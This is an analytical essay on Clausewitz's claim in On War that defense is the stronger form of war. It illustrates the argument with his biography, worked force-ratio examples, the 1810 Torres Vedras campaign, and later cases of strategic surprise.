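# Clausewitz's argument that defense is the stronger form of war

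## Clausewitz, his book and what he claimed

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general, argued in *On War* that defense is a stronger form of fighting than attack. He meant that when two sides have equal means, the side that only has to keep what it holds has the easier task. But defense can only preserve, so a side that wants to gain something must eventually attack, even though attack is the weaker form. The book began to appear in Berlin in 1832, after his death. Most people know it for the claim that war is a continuation of policy by other means, but the argument about defense takes up the longest of its eight parts.

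Clausewitz had seen invasions succeed and fail firsthand. Born in 1780, he joined the Prussian army as a cadet at twelve and first saw combat at thirteen. Christopher Bassford's *Clausewitz and His Works* traces the career that followed. In 1806 Prussia mobilized against Napoleon, and the French shattered its army at Jena and Auerstedt. Two weeks later they captured Clausewitz, then adjutant to a Prussian prince, as he covered the retreat. Prussia lost half its territory and half its population in the peace. After returning from internment in 1808, Clausewitz joined the reformers who were rebuilding the army. His work included planning a popular uprising against the occupiers, modeled on Spain's. But in 1812 the king agreed to lend Napoleon a corps for the invasion of Russia. Clausewitz and about thirty other officers resigned, and he took a Russian commission. He went through the long Russian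 retreat, fought at Borodino and watched the French army fall apart on its way home from Moscow.

Clausewitz returned to Prussian service in 1814, rose to major-general in 1818 and became administrative head of the war college in Berlin, a post that left him plenty of time to write. He died of cholera in November 1831, at fifty-one.

Clausewitz based his theory on more than the Russian campaign of 1812, even if that campaign shaped its character. Bassford points out that Clausewitz had noted long before 1812 how time and space in Russia would work against an invader, and that he later studied the campaigns of the seventeenth century, the War of the Spanish Succession and the eastern wars against the Turks. Bassford also traces some of Clausewitz's pessimism about invaders to Prussia's years under occupation.

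### An unfinished book

Clausewitz never meant to publish *On War* in his lifetime. He thought that holding it back would keep vanity and concern for his career from influencing his conclusions. When the army recalled him to active duty in 1830, he sealed the manuscripts in packets, and he never opened them again. His widow, Marie von Clausewitz, edited them with the help of her brother and some friends. *On War* filled the first three of the ten volumes of his collected works that she published.

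Clausewitz left two notes about the draft of *On War* among his papers. In one, dated July 1827, he called the first six books a still formless mass. He wanted to rework them to distinguish throughout between wars to overthrow the enemy and wars to take some land on the enemy's frontier. He had sketches for Book VII and only a rough first pass at Book VIII. He revised nothing beyond Book I, so Book VI, which contains the argument about defense, remains a draft he had already decided to change.

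The other note is undated and harsher. In it, Clausewitz calls the sixth book "a mere essay" that he would have remodeled completely, and he considers only the first chapter of Book I finished. Yet he also lists propositions that he considers evident without any difficulty, and the first is that defense is the stronger form of war, with a negative object, and attack the weaker form, with a positive object. So he was unhappy with how he had carried out Book VI but still sure of its thesis. He also states the thesis in the one finished chapter, in a short section where he promises to prove it later. Scholars disagree about how much of the supporting argument would have survived a revision.

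Book VI has thirty chapters. It first compares attack and defense in general, then covers fortresses, mountains, rivers, forests, retreat into the interior and arming the population. Book VII, on attack, was meant to mirror Book VI, and describes the gradual loss of strength that every attacker suffers. Book I introduces the inequality of the two forms and the idea of a negative aim, and Book VIII, on planning a whole war, has a chapter on defensive wars with limited aims. Abridged editions often omit Books V, VI and VII as tactical and outdated. Bassford complains about this practice, which makes it easy to mistake Clausewitz for an advocate of the offensive.

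The book has three main English translations. Colonel J. J. Graham published his in 1873, and it is free online. The literary scholar O. J. Matthijs Jolles produced the second at the University of Chicago in 1943. Michael Howard and Peter Paret published the third, now the standard one, in 1976 and revised it slightly in 1984. Bassford finds Howard and Paret readable but often too casual, and he recommends Jolles to serious readers. Graham's Victorian English is sometimes odd, as when he writes "the state of expectancy" where others would write "waiting".

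### What counts as defense

Clausewitz distinguishes tactics, the conduct of a battle, from strategy, the use of battles for the purpose of the war. Soldiers of his day tended to treat the two as one. A general who sends a column down one bank of a river because he wants any fighting to happen there is making a strategic decision. Marching the column along the ridge instead of through the valley, to be ready for an enemy, is a tactical decision. Clausewitz concedes that some cases could count as either.

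A theater of war is the region in which an army fights a campaign, including its fortresses, roads, supplies and inhabitants. Its edges need some protection, such as fortresses, natural obstacles or distance. This protection makes the theater self-contained enough that events elsewhere in the war affect it only indirectly. An army can advance in one theater while another army of the same state retreats in the next.

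Clausewitz defines defense as warding off a blow, and he gives it one distinguishing feature, which is that the defender waits for the blow to come. This applies at every scale. Infantry defends when it lets the charge come on to its bayonets. An army fights a defensive battle when it waits for the enemy to appear in front of its position, and a campaign is defensive when the army waits for the enemy to enter its theater of war.

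Defense requires more than waiting, though. An absolute defense, in which one side only received blows, would not be war, because only the other side would be fighting. Waiting therefore describes the operation as a whole, while individual acts within it can be offensive. A general may fight offensive battles in a defensive campaign, or send some of his divisions forward in a defensive battle, and even troops who never leave their position fire at the enemy. Clausewitz compares defense to a shield "formed of blows delivered with skill". By his test, Russia's campaign of 1812 was defensive because the Russians let Napoleon cross their border first, even though they later attacked his retreating army.

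The test of waiting is hard to apply when a state attacks to protect itself. Clausewitz says that Frederick the Great generally took the offensive in the Seven Years' War only because it was his best means of defense. Those operations were attacks by the test of waiting but defensive in purpose, and Clausewitz accepts both descriptions. It therefore helps to distinguish who moves first in a battle or campaign from whether a side is fighting the war to keep something or to gain something. The argument for the strength of defense draws on both waiting and the aim of keeping, which usually occur together but did not in Frederick's case.

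### The claim

In the first chapter of Book VI, Clausewitz writes that defense has a negative object, to preserve, and attack has a positive one, to conquer. Since preserving is easier than acquiring, he concludes that defense is easier than attack when both sides have equal means.

So far Clausewitz has said only that defense is easier, and he sees that this is not enough, because the two sides stand to gain different things. A conquest adds to the conqueror's means of making war, while a successful defense leaves the defender with what he already had. Since an easier task with a smaller reward is not obviously preferable, he says "that the defensive form of war is in itself stronger than the offensive", not that it is better. The words "in itself" exclude the reward from the comparison, which is between how much resistance a given force can offer and how much the same force could overcome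 if it attacked. He knew that this conclusion was "completely contrary to prevalent opinion", and he supports it with two short general proofs, one from logic and one from the practice of generals.

The force ratio, which is the attacker's strength divided by the defender's, makes the claim more exact. If attack and defense were equally strong forms, two armies that differed only in role and size would have even chances of winning at a ratio of 1. If Clausewitz is right, the attacker needs a ratio above 1 for an even chance. In Book I he calls the superiority of defense, rightly understood, "very great, and much greater than may appear at first sight", but he gives no number there or in the chapter that states the claim.

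Clausewitz's claim that defense is stronger when means are equal depends heavily on what counts as "means". In the second chapter of Book VI he sets aside numbers, bravery and discipline, since they help an attacker as much as a defender and have no particular connection with either form. He compares the two forms by surprise, the advantage of ground and the ability to strike from several directions. He therefore treats troops as means and ground as part of the form. A skeptic could object that a fortress or a steep hill is as much a means of war as a battalion is, and that much of the defender's superiority would vanish if the two sides were equal in those as well. The objection has some force. The best answer is in Book V, where Clausewitz observes that high ground mostly helps the side that stands still, because an attacker has to leave it behind when he advances. An advantage that only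 one form can use is fairly credited to that form. But this answer works only where the ground or something else favors the side that waits. Without such advantages, the claim is reduced to the proposition that keeping is easier than getting.

Clausewitz applies his claim to both battles and campaigns. He writes that defense remains in strategy what it was in tactics, and that the theater of war is to the campaign what the position is to the battle. At least one modern interpreter, Bassford, disagrees about this range. He holds that the general argument does not apply to tactics, because new weapons can favor either side there, and he looks for its real strength in strategy and politics. On his reading, a run of successful assaults with some new weapon would leave the core of the argument untouched, but on Clausewitz's own wording it would count as evidence against the claim.

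The best example of what the claim can explain is in Book I, where Clausewitz asks why armies spend most of a war doing nothing. This looks irrational because the two enemies' interests are opposed. If one side will be better placed in four weeks, the other ought to attack today. Clausewitz answers that the other side wants a decision today but would rather be attacked than attack. It will attack only if the benefit of having the decision now, and not in four weeks, is greater than the advantage it gives up by not defending. When defense is much stronger, the benefit is often too small, and both armies have good reason to sit still. He thinks this causes most of the idle periods in war. This is suggestive evidence at most for the strength of defense, because he goes straight on to name a second cause, poor information about the enemy, which would produce idleness even if attack and defense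 were equally strong.

### What he does not claim

Clausewitz's comparison assumes that both sides have equal means, which they seldom do in real wars, so it does not imply that defenders usually win. In Book V he insists that numbers were becoming more decisive every day, as European armies grew alike in weapons and training, and he says that modern military history contains no battle in which an army beat another twice its size. A large enough attacker will win even though defense is the stronger form. Bassford remarks that many people unaccountably miss this.

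Any test of the claim that counts victories has to adjust for the relative strength of the two sides. Weak armies choose defense more often than strong ones do because it helps them. Defenders might therefore lose most of their wars, and defense could still be the stronger form, since they might have lost sooner or more heavily had they attacked.

Clausewitz claims that defense is the stronger way of fighting, even when the army using it is small, tired and badly led. He expects the defender to be the weaker side. In his account, a general defends because he is too weak to do anything else, and defending makes up for part of that weakness.

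Clausewitz writes that one should use defense, the stronger form, only as long as weakness compels it, and drop it as soon as one is strong enough to pursue a positive aim. A successful defense usually improves the defender's position, so a war naturally begins with defense and ends with attack. In his view, a defender who wins and never strikes back has misunderstood the purpose of defense.

Apart from the two general proofs, Clausewitz gives four kinds of reasons for the claim. First, any time the attacker fails to use benefits the defender, who only has to stay where he is. Second, the defender knows the ground, has prepared it and can hide in it, while the attacker must approach on roads where everyone can see him. Third, the inhabitants of an invaded country may take up arms, and states that fear the conqueror may come to the defender's help. Fourth, an attack weakens as it advances,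 because it has to leave garrisons behind and guard a lengthening supply line, until it reaches what Clausewitz called the culminating point, where the attacker has just enough strength left to hold what he has taken. These reasons rest on different facts, so any of them can fail in a particular case while the rest hold.

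## Waiting, and why unused time counts for the defender

Clausewitz's first reason for the strength of defense is that the defender benefits from time that passes unused. The defender, Clausewitz writes, "reaps where he has not sowed", because an invader must act to gain anything. If the invader fails to act because he misjudges the situation, loses his nerve or is lazy, the defender still holds everything he held before.

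Clausewitz compares the defender's advantage from unused time to possession in law and quotes the Latin proverb *beati sunt possidentes*, blessed are those in possession. Someone who lives in a disputed house can stay there while the claimant collects evidence and pays lawyers. If the claimant never sues, the occupant keeps the house. In war, too, the side that wants a change has to bring it about.

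The argument about waiting contains two claims that need different support. The first, that every day without a decision is a small success for the defender, follows from his aim. The second is that delay also makes the defender stronger relative to his enemy. Clausewitz says flatly in Book VI that every loss of time must somehow weaken the side that suffers it, but whether it does depends on armies, food and reinforcements, and the claim can turn out to be false.

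### Why both armies may sit still

A defender can gain this benefit only if wars contain a lot of unused time. Clausewitz thought they did, partly because each general would rather be attacked than attack. In Book III he adds that an army that gives up the defensive loses the extra strength that defending provides, and its enemy gains the same amount. If that extra strength is *b*, attacking shifts the balance of strength between the two armies by 2*b*.

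Suppose one army has a strength of 100 and the other 130, and that defending adds 20 while attacking subtracts 20. If the larger army attacks, it fights with 110 against 120. If the smaller one attacks, it does far worse, with 80 against 150. Both generals therefore have a sound reason to wait, even though one army is clearly stronger, and the same is true whenever the gap in strength is less than 40.

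This kind of stalemate favors the defender, because as long as the attacker hasn't taken the province he came for, the defender has protected it.

Besides the strength of defense and poor information, Clausewitz blames armies' idleness on fear of danger and responsibility. Even together, he says, these three causes would hardly explain the older European wars, in which armies spent nine-tenths of their time inactive. The governments in those wars often had small aims and risked little for them. He contrasts these wars with Napoleon's campaigns, in which the fighting rarely stopped. So how much free time a defender can expect depends a good deal on how badly the attacker wants to win.

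### Four ways to wait

In Book VI, Chapter 8, Clausewitz describes four ways to defend a theater of war, ordered by how long the defender waits before the decisive fight. Most of his examples come from Frederick the Great's campaigns.

The defender who waits least attacks as soon as the invader enters the theater. Frederick did this at Hohenfriedberg in 1745, attacking the Austrians as they came down from the Silesian mountains. The defender gains little from such a short wait, because the invader's troops are still fresh and few have been left behind as garrisons. He also loses little, although the fighting now takes place on his own land rather than on the enemy's, where it would have been if he had attacked first.

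Alternatively, the defender can take up a position near the frontier and attack when the enemy comes up to it, as Frederick did at Soor in 1745 and Rossbach in 1757. The defender may gain no time if the invader marches straight at him, but the battle is no longer certain, because the invader may see the position and decide not to fight. In exchange, the defender lets the invader overrun more ground and stay on it longer.

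A third method is to stay in the position and wait for the enemy to attack it. Clausewitz's example is Frederick's fortified camp at Bunzelwitz in 1761. The invader has to find the resolve to attack prepared defenses, and Clausewitz observes that many generals have marched up to such positions and given up at the last moment. An invader who attacks and fails is in poor condition to meet a counterattack. But this method lets the invader choose when to attack, and he may first occupy the land he has already taken for weeks.

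The defender waits longest when he retreats into the interior, as Russia did on the largest scale in 1812. The invader has to leave men along his road and besiege or blockade the fortresses he passes, which can take months. Attacking deep inside a hostile country also takes more nerve than attacking at the border, and a hesitant commander may persuade himself that he has conquered enough. But the defender gives up whole provinces, perhaps with their stores and workshops. He also risks a collapse of morale, since soldiers and civilians can seldom tell a planned retreat from a flight.

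Clausewitz holds that the defender's power grows at each step, and his counterstroke with it, because he has postponed his resistance without weakening it. His losses grow too. Clausewitz says the defender strengthens himself for the present at the expense of the future, "that is to say, he borrows", like anyone too poor for his circumstances. Losing a province doesn't reduce the number of soldiers in today's battle line, but it does reduce the money, recruits and food available next year, by which time the defender hopes to have the province back.

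A general should therefore wait no longer than he needs to. If he can win at the frontier, he has no reason to let the enemy march through his country. Frederick attacked at Hohenfriedberg but dug in at Bunzelwitz, and Clausewitz attributes the difference to how badly he was outnumbered the second time. Napoleon, who usually attacked, also went on the defensive at Leipzig in 1813 once he was outnumbered.

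All of this depends on the invader having some reason to fear a battle. Clausewitz says that the maneuvers and positions that stopped the cautious Austrian marshal Daun would have been folly against Napoleon, who pushed past them to get the battle he expected to win. Clausewitz also distrusts the explanations given for the many old campaigns in which an invader went home without fighting. Commanders tended to blame impassable rivers and unassailable hills, when often their governments had hardly wanted to attack. Such campaigns are weak evidence that waiting works, because a half-hearted invader might have gone home anyway.

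### Torres Vedras

Napoleon's third invasion of Portugal is a better test, because the invader was in earnest. In 1810 Marshal André Masséna marched in with about 65,000 men. Viscount Wellington, who commanded the British and Portuguese armies, had been preparing for most of a year. From November 1809 his engineers and Portuguese workers fortified the hills north of Lisbon between the Atlantic and the river Tagus. While they worked, the Spanish garrison of Ciudad Rodrigo, a fortress near the border, held up the French from late April until 10 July.

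Wellington fought Masséna on the ridge of Bussaco on 27 September and beat him off, then kept retreating to the fortifications now known as the Lines of Torres Vedras. The British Historical Society of Portugal counts 152 forts. Portuguese militia and local levies manned them so that the regular troops could go wherever the French attacked. The Portuguese government had also ordered the peasants to carry off or destroy all the food in the path of the French.

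French cavalry ran into the outer line on 11 October. Masséna rode up three days later and watched a skirmish at the village of Sobral in which the two sides together lost fewer than 200 men. He stayed in front of the lines for a month without making a serious attack, hoping for reinforcements while his men searched the countryside for food. By early November one of his generals could count only on the troops on outpost duty, because most of the rest were away foraging. The last party to return had been gone nine days.

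The balance between the two armies moved steadily toward Wellington. These are rough counts of effective troops, without the Portuguese militia:

| Date | Wellington's army | Masséna's army | Defender's strength divided by attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bussaco, September 1810 | 52,000 | 65,000 | 0.80 |
| Early November 1810 | 58,600 | 50,000 | 1.17 |
| December 1810 | 58,000 | 45,000 | 1.29 |

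About 6,500 infantry joined Wellington in the autumn, most of them by sea. A Spanish force also joined him, and he counted 5,000 of its men in November. Meanwhile, the French were losing men to hunger, sickness and desertion.

Clausewitz's use of Torres Vedras as a pure case of an invader ruined by his own efforts, not by the defender's fighting, fits the month in front of the lines but not the whole campaign. Masséna had lost about 10,000 men before he got there, many of them at Bussaco and at Coimbra, where Portuguese militia captured his hospitals. His army's hunger also depended on armed men, because militia and irregulars around the French rear kept foragers inside a limited area. Without them, Masséna could have fed his army from a much larger part of Portugal. Clausewitz himself says elsewhere in the chapter that a starving army turns back because the defender's army prevents it from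 finding food.

Wellington had a good chance to attack in early November. One French corps of about 10,000 infantry was exposed at Sobral, with its main support at least eleven miles behind, and he could have brought 30,000 men against it. He declined, preferring what he called "the safe game". He reckoned that even a victory might bring Marshal Soult from southern Spain with 50,000 more Frenchmen, and that hunger would defeat the French with fewer losses to his own army. He was probably too cautious, since destroying that corps might have driven the French out of Portugal months earlier. But his reasoning was consistent, because he expected the balance to keep improving if he waited and feared that attacking would make it worse.

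Masséna slipped away on the night of 14 November to Santarém, where there was still food to find. Wellington expected hunger to force him out by December, but Masséna held on until March 1811. Peasants had hidden much of the grain they were supposed to destroy, and French soldiers became good at finding it. The people who had fled the abandoned districts spent the winter behind the lines in villages and camps of huts, bearing the kind of hardship that Clausewitz compared to interest on a loan.

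### When waiting pays

Clausewitz writes that the defender should postpone the decision as long as he is gaining strength and the invader is losing it. He states this condition only in words, but a ratio can make it exact. If the defender's chances depend on the ratio of his strength to the invader's, waiting improves them only while that ratio is rising, which happens when his strength has the higher percentage growth rate. The defender can therefore gain from delay even while his own army shrinks, provided the invader's shrinks by a larger percentage.

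Take a defender with a strength of 60 and an attacker with 100. The defender grows by 3% a month and the attacker shrinks by 5%. After *t* months the ratio is

*D*/*A* = 0.6 × (1.03 / 0.95)^*t*

and it reaches 1 when *t* = ln(1/0.6) / ln(1.03/0.95), or about 6.3 months. By then each side has a strength of about 72.

If defense is the stronger form, the dates when each side can attack with an even chance matter as well as the date of parity. Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times the other side's strength for an even chance. The invader starts with 1.67 times the defender's strength, so he should attack at once. After about 1.3 months, his advantage falls below 1.5. The defender needs about 11.3 months to reach 1.5 times the invader's strength and strike back with an even chance. For the ten months in between, neither side can attack with an even chance. This is one of Clausewitz's pauses, and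 here it benefits only the defender.

With the rates reversed, the defender shrinks by 5% a month and the attacker grows by 3%. After the same 6.3 months the defender has 43 and the attacker 120, nearly three times as much. The defender still keeps his territory for as long as the attacker delays, and that may be worth something, especially if he expects help from elsewhere. But each month makes the eventual battle harder to win, so if he is going to fight at all, he should do it early.

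A defender can also misjudge his position if he looks only at his own growth. If his strength grows by 3% a month and the attacker's by 5%, he will be 43% stronger after a year, but the ratio of his strength to the attacker's will have fallen from 0.6 to 0.48.

Real armies don't gain or lose strength at constant rates. An invader loses fewer men once he stops marching, and reinforcements arrive in groups. On 26 December 1810 about 6,000 fresh troops reached Masséna, roughly replacing the men lost to hunger and sickness since early November. Waiting still helped the defender, because the new men had to eat from the same exhausted fields, but someone counting only soldiers would have concluded that it no longer did. "Strength" in this test has to include the means to keep an army in place, which are harder to count than men.

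### When delay helps the attacker

In a siege, time often favors the attacker, though a delay that fails to save one defender can help another. Ciudad Rodrigo had a garrison of 5,500, and the French lost only about 1,500 men before it surrendered in July 1810. Clausewitz allows for this, saying that a besieged fortress gives the defender time only until it is likely to fall, and that someone has to relieve it before then. The garrison's eleven weeks of waiting ended in defeat, but they helped Wellington, because his workers were still building the lines.

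Masséna's army owed much to a delay. History of War's *Masséna’s invasion of Portugal, September 1810-March 1811*, an online outline of the campaign, traces the invasion's origins to 1809, when Napoleon ended his war with Austria after winning at Wagram, which freed large numbers of reinforcements for Spain. Portugal's defenders also used the interval, but defending did not guarantee that they would gain more from it than the French.

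Napoleon and Wellington both believed that time was on their side. In November 1810 Napoleon told General Foy, whom Masséna had sent to Paris for help, that he would wear the British down in a regular campaign because they couldn't match his numbers. He said nothing was lost as long as Masséna stayed opposite Lisbon. Wellington expected the French in front of him to run out of food. He was right that food mattered more than numbers, although his estimate of when it would run out was wrong by two months or more.

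The winter of 1813 is harder to judge. After his defeat at Leipzig, Napoleon retreated across the Rhine with 40,000 or 50,000 men and made a show of defending it. His enemies delayed crossing for about six weeks, until reinforcements arrived. Clausewitz calls those weeks infinitely valuable to Napoleon, who otherwise could not have fought in front of Paris. But the delay also gave the attackers their reinforcements, and in the spring of 1814 they defeated him and took Paris.

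Clausewitz could reply that he credits the defender only with time the attacker leaves unused, and that a general who spends six weeks bringing up siege guns or fresh divisions has used that time. This defends his remark about reaping without sowing, but the claim then says much less, because it no longer tells a defender whether a particular delay will help him. The remark also fits Torres Vedras badly in one respect, because Wellington had prepared extensively. If he had built nothing during the winter of 1809, the French delays of 1810 would have helped him far less.

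Clausewitz also argues that the benefit of waiting eventually runs out. An army that holds the frontier can accept a stalemate, because the invader still lacks the land he came for. If the defender retreats into the interior, the invader holds that land, and although Clausewitz calls it "only lent to him", the defender still has to get it back. Once the invader stops getting weaker, or the loss of the occupied provinces starts to weaken the defender's army, the defender gains nothing more by waiting. He then has to force a decision, with a battle or with a threat serious enough to make the enemy leave.

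Clausewitz says that no general rule can fix this date, although winter is the usual turning point. A defender who lets the enemy winter on captured land must usually regard it as lost. His exception is Masséna, who spent the winter in Portugal and still had to leave in the spring.

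## Ground, surprise and prepared positions

An army that waits for the enemy usually knows where it will fight and can hide there before the enemy arrives. Clausewitz's second reason for the strength of defense is that this gives the defender most of the advantages that win battles. The advantages he compares are surprise, ground and attacks from several sides.

Clausewitz uses "surprise" to mean confronting the enemy with far more troops at some point than they expected, which an army can do without being larger overall. Ground includes the slopes, marshes and hedges that slow an advance, and anything that hides troops from view. Even ordinary country helps the side that knows it. An attack from several sides works because the troops under attack take fire from two directions and fear losing their line of retreat.

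Clausewitz credits the defender with the whole benefit of ground and most of the benefit of surprise and of attack from several sides. Giving the defender most of the surprise seems odd, since the attacker decides when the battle starts.

### How a defender surprises an attacker

Clausewitz says that the attacker can surprise the defender only once, by attacking the defender's whole army with his own. He has to approach by roads and paths where the defender can watch him. The defender stays out of sight almost until the decisive moment, so he can keep surprising the attacker throughout the battle with the strength and direction of his smaller attacks.

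Suppose each army has 30,000 men. The attacker advances in three columns of 10,000, along roads the defender can see from a ridge. The defender shows 10,000 men on the ridge and keeps 20,000 behind it. In the morning he sends 12,000 of them into the flank of one column, and in the afternoon the other 8,000 against another. Each time, the column meets troops it didn't know were there. The attacker can hold back a reserve too, but the defender will probably see it coming.

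Clausewitz divides the advantage of attacking from several sides in the same way. The attacker can more easily march around the defender's whole army because it is standing still. Once the fighting starts, the defender can more easily hit part of the attacker's army from two sides.

Frederick the Great surprised an attacker at Liegnitz in 1760 by leaving a position he had just taken up and moving to another during the night. The Austrian general Laudon was unprepared for the change when he attacked, and lost 10,000 men and 70 guns. But Clausewitz admits that luck played a large part, since Frederick moved only because he disliked the first position.

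The defender's advantage depends on seeing more than the enemy can. Clausewitz thought scouting had become nearly useless against a well-hidden army, but this is no longer true. Slusher, in *The Challenge of Military Surprise in an Open World*, argues that surprise is much harder to achieve when anyone can track movements, though far from obsolete. Better surveillance exposes the defender's hidden reserves as well as the attacker's marching columns. It probably narrows the defender's advantage without reversing it, because troops who stay in one place can dig in and camouflage themselves more easily than troops on the march.

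### The same factors in a campaign

In strategy, Clausewitz keeps the three tactical factors and adds three more: help from the theater of war, the support of the people, and what he calls moral forces, such as courage and confidence.

| Factor | Who benefits | Clausewitz's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Defender | He has the same advantage as in battle |
| Surprise | Attacker | It can be decisive, but only if the defender makes a serious mistake |
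| Attack from several sides | Attacker at first, often the defender later | It works mainly by threatening supply lines, and the attacker's grow longer as he advances |
| Theater of war | Defender | He stays near his fortresses and stores, while the attacker leaves his own behind |
| Support of the people | Usually the defender | He loses it if he is defending on foreign soil |
| Moral forces | Both | Disorder in the enemy's ranks helps the attacker most, but it usually comes after the decisive blow |

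Clausewitz also concedes that troops gain confidence from knowing they are the attackers. He considers this advantage small because victory or defeat soon affects their morale more.

Attacks from several sides are less effective in a campaign than in a battle. Armies at opposite ends of a theater cannot catch an enemy in a crossfire, and they can seldom block every road he might use to retreat. An attacker who sends his armies in from different directions also gives the defender interior lines, which means that the defender, in the middle, has less distance to cover to get from one attacking army to another than those armies have to cover to reach each other.

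In *Auszüge aus Vom Kriege*, a set of German extracts from *On War*, Clausewitz gives three German miles, or about 22 kilometers, as a normal day's march. Suppose two armies of 40,000 men approach from the east and west, and a defender with 60,000 stands midway, 18 German miles from each. All three start marching on the same day, and the defender heads west. After three days he meets the western army and fights it with 60,000 men against 40,000. The eastern army is still 18 German miles behind him, six days' march away, which is too far to help. If he wins within a day and loses 8,000 men, he can meet the eastern army two and a half days later with 52,000 men against 40,000. He would outnumber the attackers in both battles, although they had 80,000 men in all.

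Interior lines help only if the defender can beat one attacking army before the other arrives, which is difficult over short distances. If the eastern and western armies each start only one German mile away, the eastern army needs just a third of a day's march to reach the defender's rear once the western battle begins, and it will probably arrive before he has won. This is why Clausewitz thinks interior lines matter more in strategy than in tactics. Long distances also make it easier to hide a march, usually for at least a day and sometimes for weeks.

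In 1814, while defending France, Napoleon surprised the Prussian marshal Blücher, who had separated from the main allied army. Blücher's troops were strung out along the Marne over three days' march. Napoleon reached them in two days and beat them piece by piece. Clausewitz says Blücher's losses were nearly as heavy as those of a defeat in a great battle. Napoleon was lucky as well as fast, because he didn't know how exposed Blücher was. The year before, he had twice turned suddenly on Blücher from Dresden and gained nothing either time.

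An attacker who gets between two defending armies also has interior lines. Clausewitz argues only that an attacker's ability to converge doesn't by itself make attack the stronger form, because converging attacks promise greater results but interior lines are safer.

### Can surprise win a war?

Clausewitz concedes that surprise matters far more in strategy than in tactics, because in strategy it "often finishes the war at one stroke". *Co-Opting Clausewitz* (Smith, 2023) identifies surprise as the only factor that Clausewitz thought distinctly favored attack. But Clausewitz argues that a war-ending surprise requires the defender to make a great, uncommon and decisive error, so it does little to change the balance between attack and defense.

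Clausewitz thought such errors were uncommon because preparing for war took months, and an army had to fill its storehouses and make long marches that revealed where it was going. A general could more easily gain a day or two on the enemy, but Clausewitz found few cases in which this had led to anything great. The exceptions he acknowledged included Frederick's invasion of Silesia, which came as a complete surprise, and Napoleon's crossing of the Alps in 1800, after which an enemy army surrendered its whole theater of war.

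Later evidence suggests that defenders make this kind of mistake more often than Clausewitz thought. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts examines mid-twentieth-century cases including Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. He concludes that the attacks succeeded because political leaders disbelieved the warnings, not because intelligence services failed to give any. The Forge, an Australian defense publication, places Betts in an orthodox school that considers surprise inherent in international politics.

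*Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) explains why a strong, watchful defender might keep making the same mistake. The riskier a plan looks, the less the stronger side believes anyone would try it. That side then prepares less, which makes the plan less risky. Wirtz applies this to Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. According to reports he cites, Israeli intelligence had a copy of the plan at least a year earlier. Officials dismissed it because they assumed the raiders would have to fight an alert army. Days before the attack, Israeli intelligence judged Hamas could break through the border barrier in a few places at most. About 4,000 raiders broke through in about thirty places, while the units guarding the border were at half strength for a holiday. They killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages.

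Clausewitz is right that a successful surprise usually involves a serious mistake, but wrong to treat the mistake as exceptional. He also applies a double standard. He counts the benefit of time an invader wastes through misjudgment or laziness as a strength of defense, but when a defender ignores a warning, he blames the defender instead of counting the benefit as a strength of attack.

In the fifth chapter of Book VI, Clausewitz describes defense as it ought to be, with a trained army, sound fortresses and every possible preparation. He says the weaker side should always be armed so that nobody can take it by surprise. On this reading, defense is the stronger form of war for a side that is ready to defend itself. This makes the claim more plausible but narrower, because it leaves open how often defenders will be ready.

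After a surprise attack, a defender can still use his other advantages, but only if he survives the first blow. The Hamas raid was meant to reach the West Bank but lost momentum about halfway there, and as Wirtz points out, Hamas then had to fight a war of attrition against a much stronger army. The foreword to Colin Gray's monograph on strategic surprise suggests that technology has greatly improved the chances of decisive attacks at short notice. If so, the months of visible preparation that Clausewitz pointed to protect a defender less than they did in his day.

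### Why mountains can hurt a defender

Clausewitz argues that mountains are usually a bad place for a defending army that wants to win a decisive battle. If ground helped defenders mainly by getting in the attacker's way, mountains should be the best place to defend. He knew that most people thought they were, and was pleased to find that Archduke Charles, the Austrian commander and military historian, agreed with him.

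Clausewitz thinks people overestimate how much mountains help the defender because they have watched armies march through them. Anyone who sees a long column struggling up a narrow pass with its wagons will imagine a few hundred men scattering it. But an army attacking a mountain position doesn't move that way, and infantry can cross a lot of country that has no roads.

Mountains help a small force that only has to gain time. A steep slope protects its front, and ravines on either side make the enemy spend perhaps half a day going around it. The force has succeeded if help is coming or if it only had to hold for that long.

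A general who tries to protect a whole mountain range with a chain of such posts runs into trouble, because the attacker can concentrate against one of them, and once he breaks through there, the strength of the others hardly matters. The defender can't easily send help because there are few roads, and he can't see the enemy's movements well. If the attacker gets behind him and blocks a valley, the defender may be unable to escape. Clausewitz says this is why Austrian forces defending Swiss valleys so often had between a third and half of their men captured. He thinks a Spanish army that feels strong enough for a decisive battle should wait behind the river Ebro instead of splitting up among fifteen passes in the Pyrenees.

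Clausewitz thinks the Pyrenees can still help protect Spain. Small detachments can delay an invader there while the main army waits in the plain. An invader who wins a battle also has to defend what he has taken, and the mountains then cause him the same problems they cause other defenders, especially if the inhabitants take up arms.

Rivers generally suit a large defending army better than a small one, because a large army can often move quickly along the bank. Clausewitz imagines an attacker who needs 24 hours to build a bridge and can ferry 20,000 men across in that time. If the defender can bring 20,000 men to the crossing within 12 hours, he will outnumber the 10,000 who have crossed by two to one. After allowing time for news to arrive, Clausewitz estimates that troops can cover about four German miles in those 12 hours. Three groups of 20,000 can therefore guard 24 German miles, or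 about 180 kilometers. The defense of the river ends once the enemy is across at one point, and Clausewitz admits that history has few examples of success. This simple calculation also ignores feints.

A large defending army therefore needs ground that makes its front hard to attack and gives its reserves cover and room to move. Clausewitz says that the whole advantage of ground belongs to the defender, but he also says that mountains favor the attacker in a decisive battle. The two claims are consistent only if the defender can choose where to fight. A government that insists on holding a mountain province at all costs takes that choice away from its general.

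### Positions the enemy can avoid

Fortifications can make up for poor ground or a shortage of men. Clausewitz says that four or five thousand troops may be invincible under the walls of a fortress but would be lost in even the strongest camp in open country. The Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy's Verities* summarizes the American military historian Trevor Dupuy's theory of combat, in which favorable terrain and prepared positions greatly increase a defender's fighting power, while the attacker has an inherent advantage in initiative.

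An attacker can use that initiative to march past a strong position, which then protects the country only if the troops in it can threaten his flank or supply line. Like the positions that stopped Daun, this threat works against a cautious enemy, but a bold one may turn and attack while the defender has no safe way to retreat. In 1806 Napoleon attacked and destroyed a Prussian army that held such a position beside his line of advance. Clausewitz still thought the position was good. By his count, if the Prussian commander had made his arrangements the day before, he could have had 80,000 men to meet the 60,000 French who crossed the river Saale.

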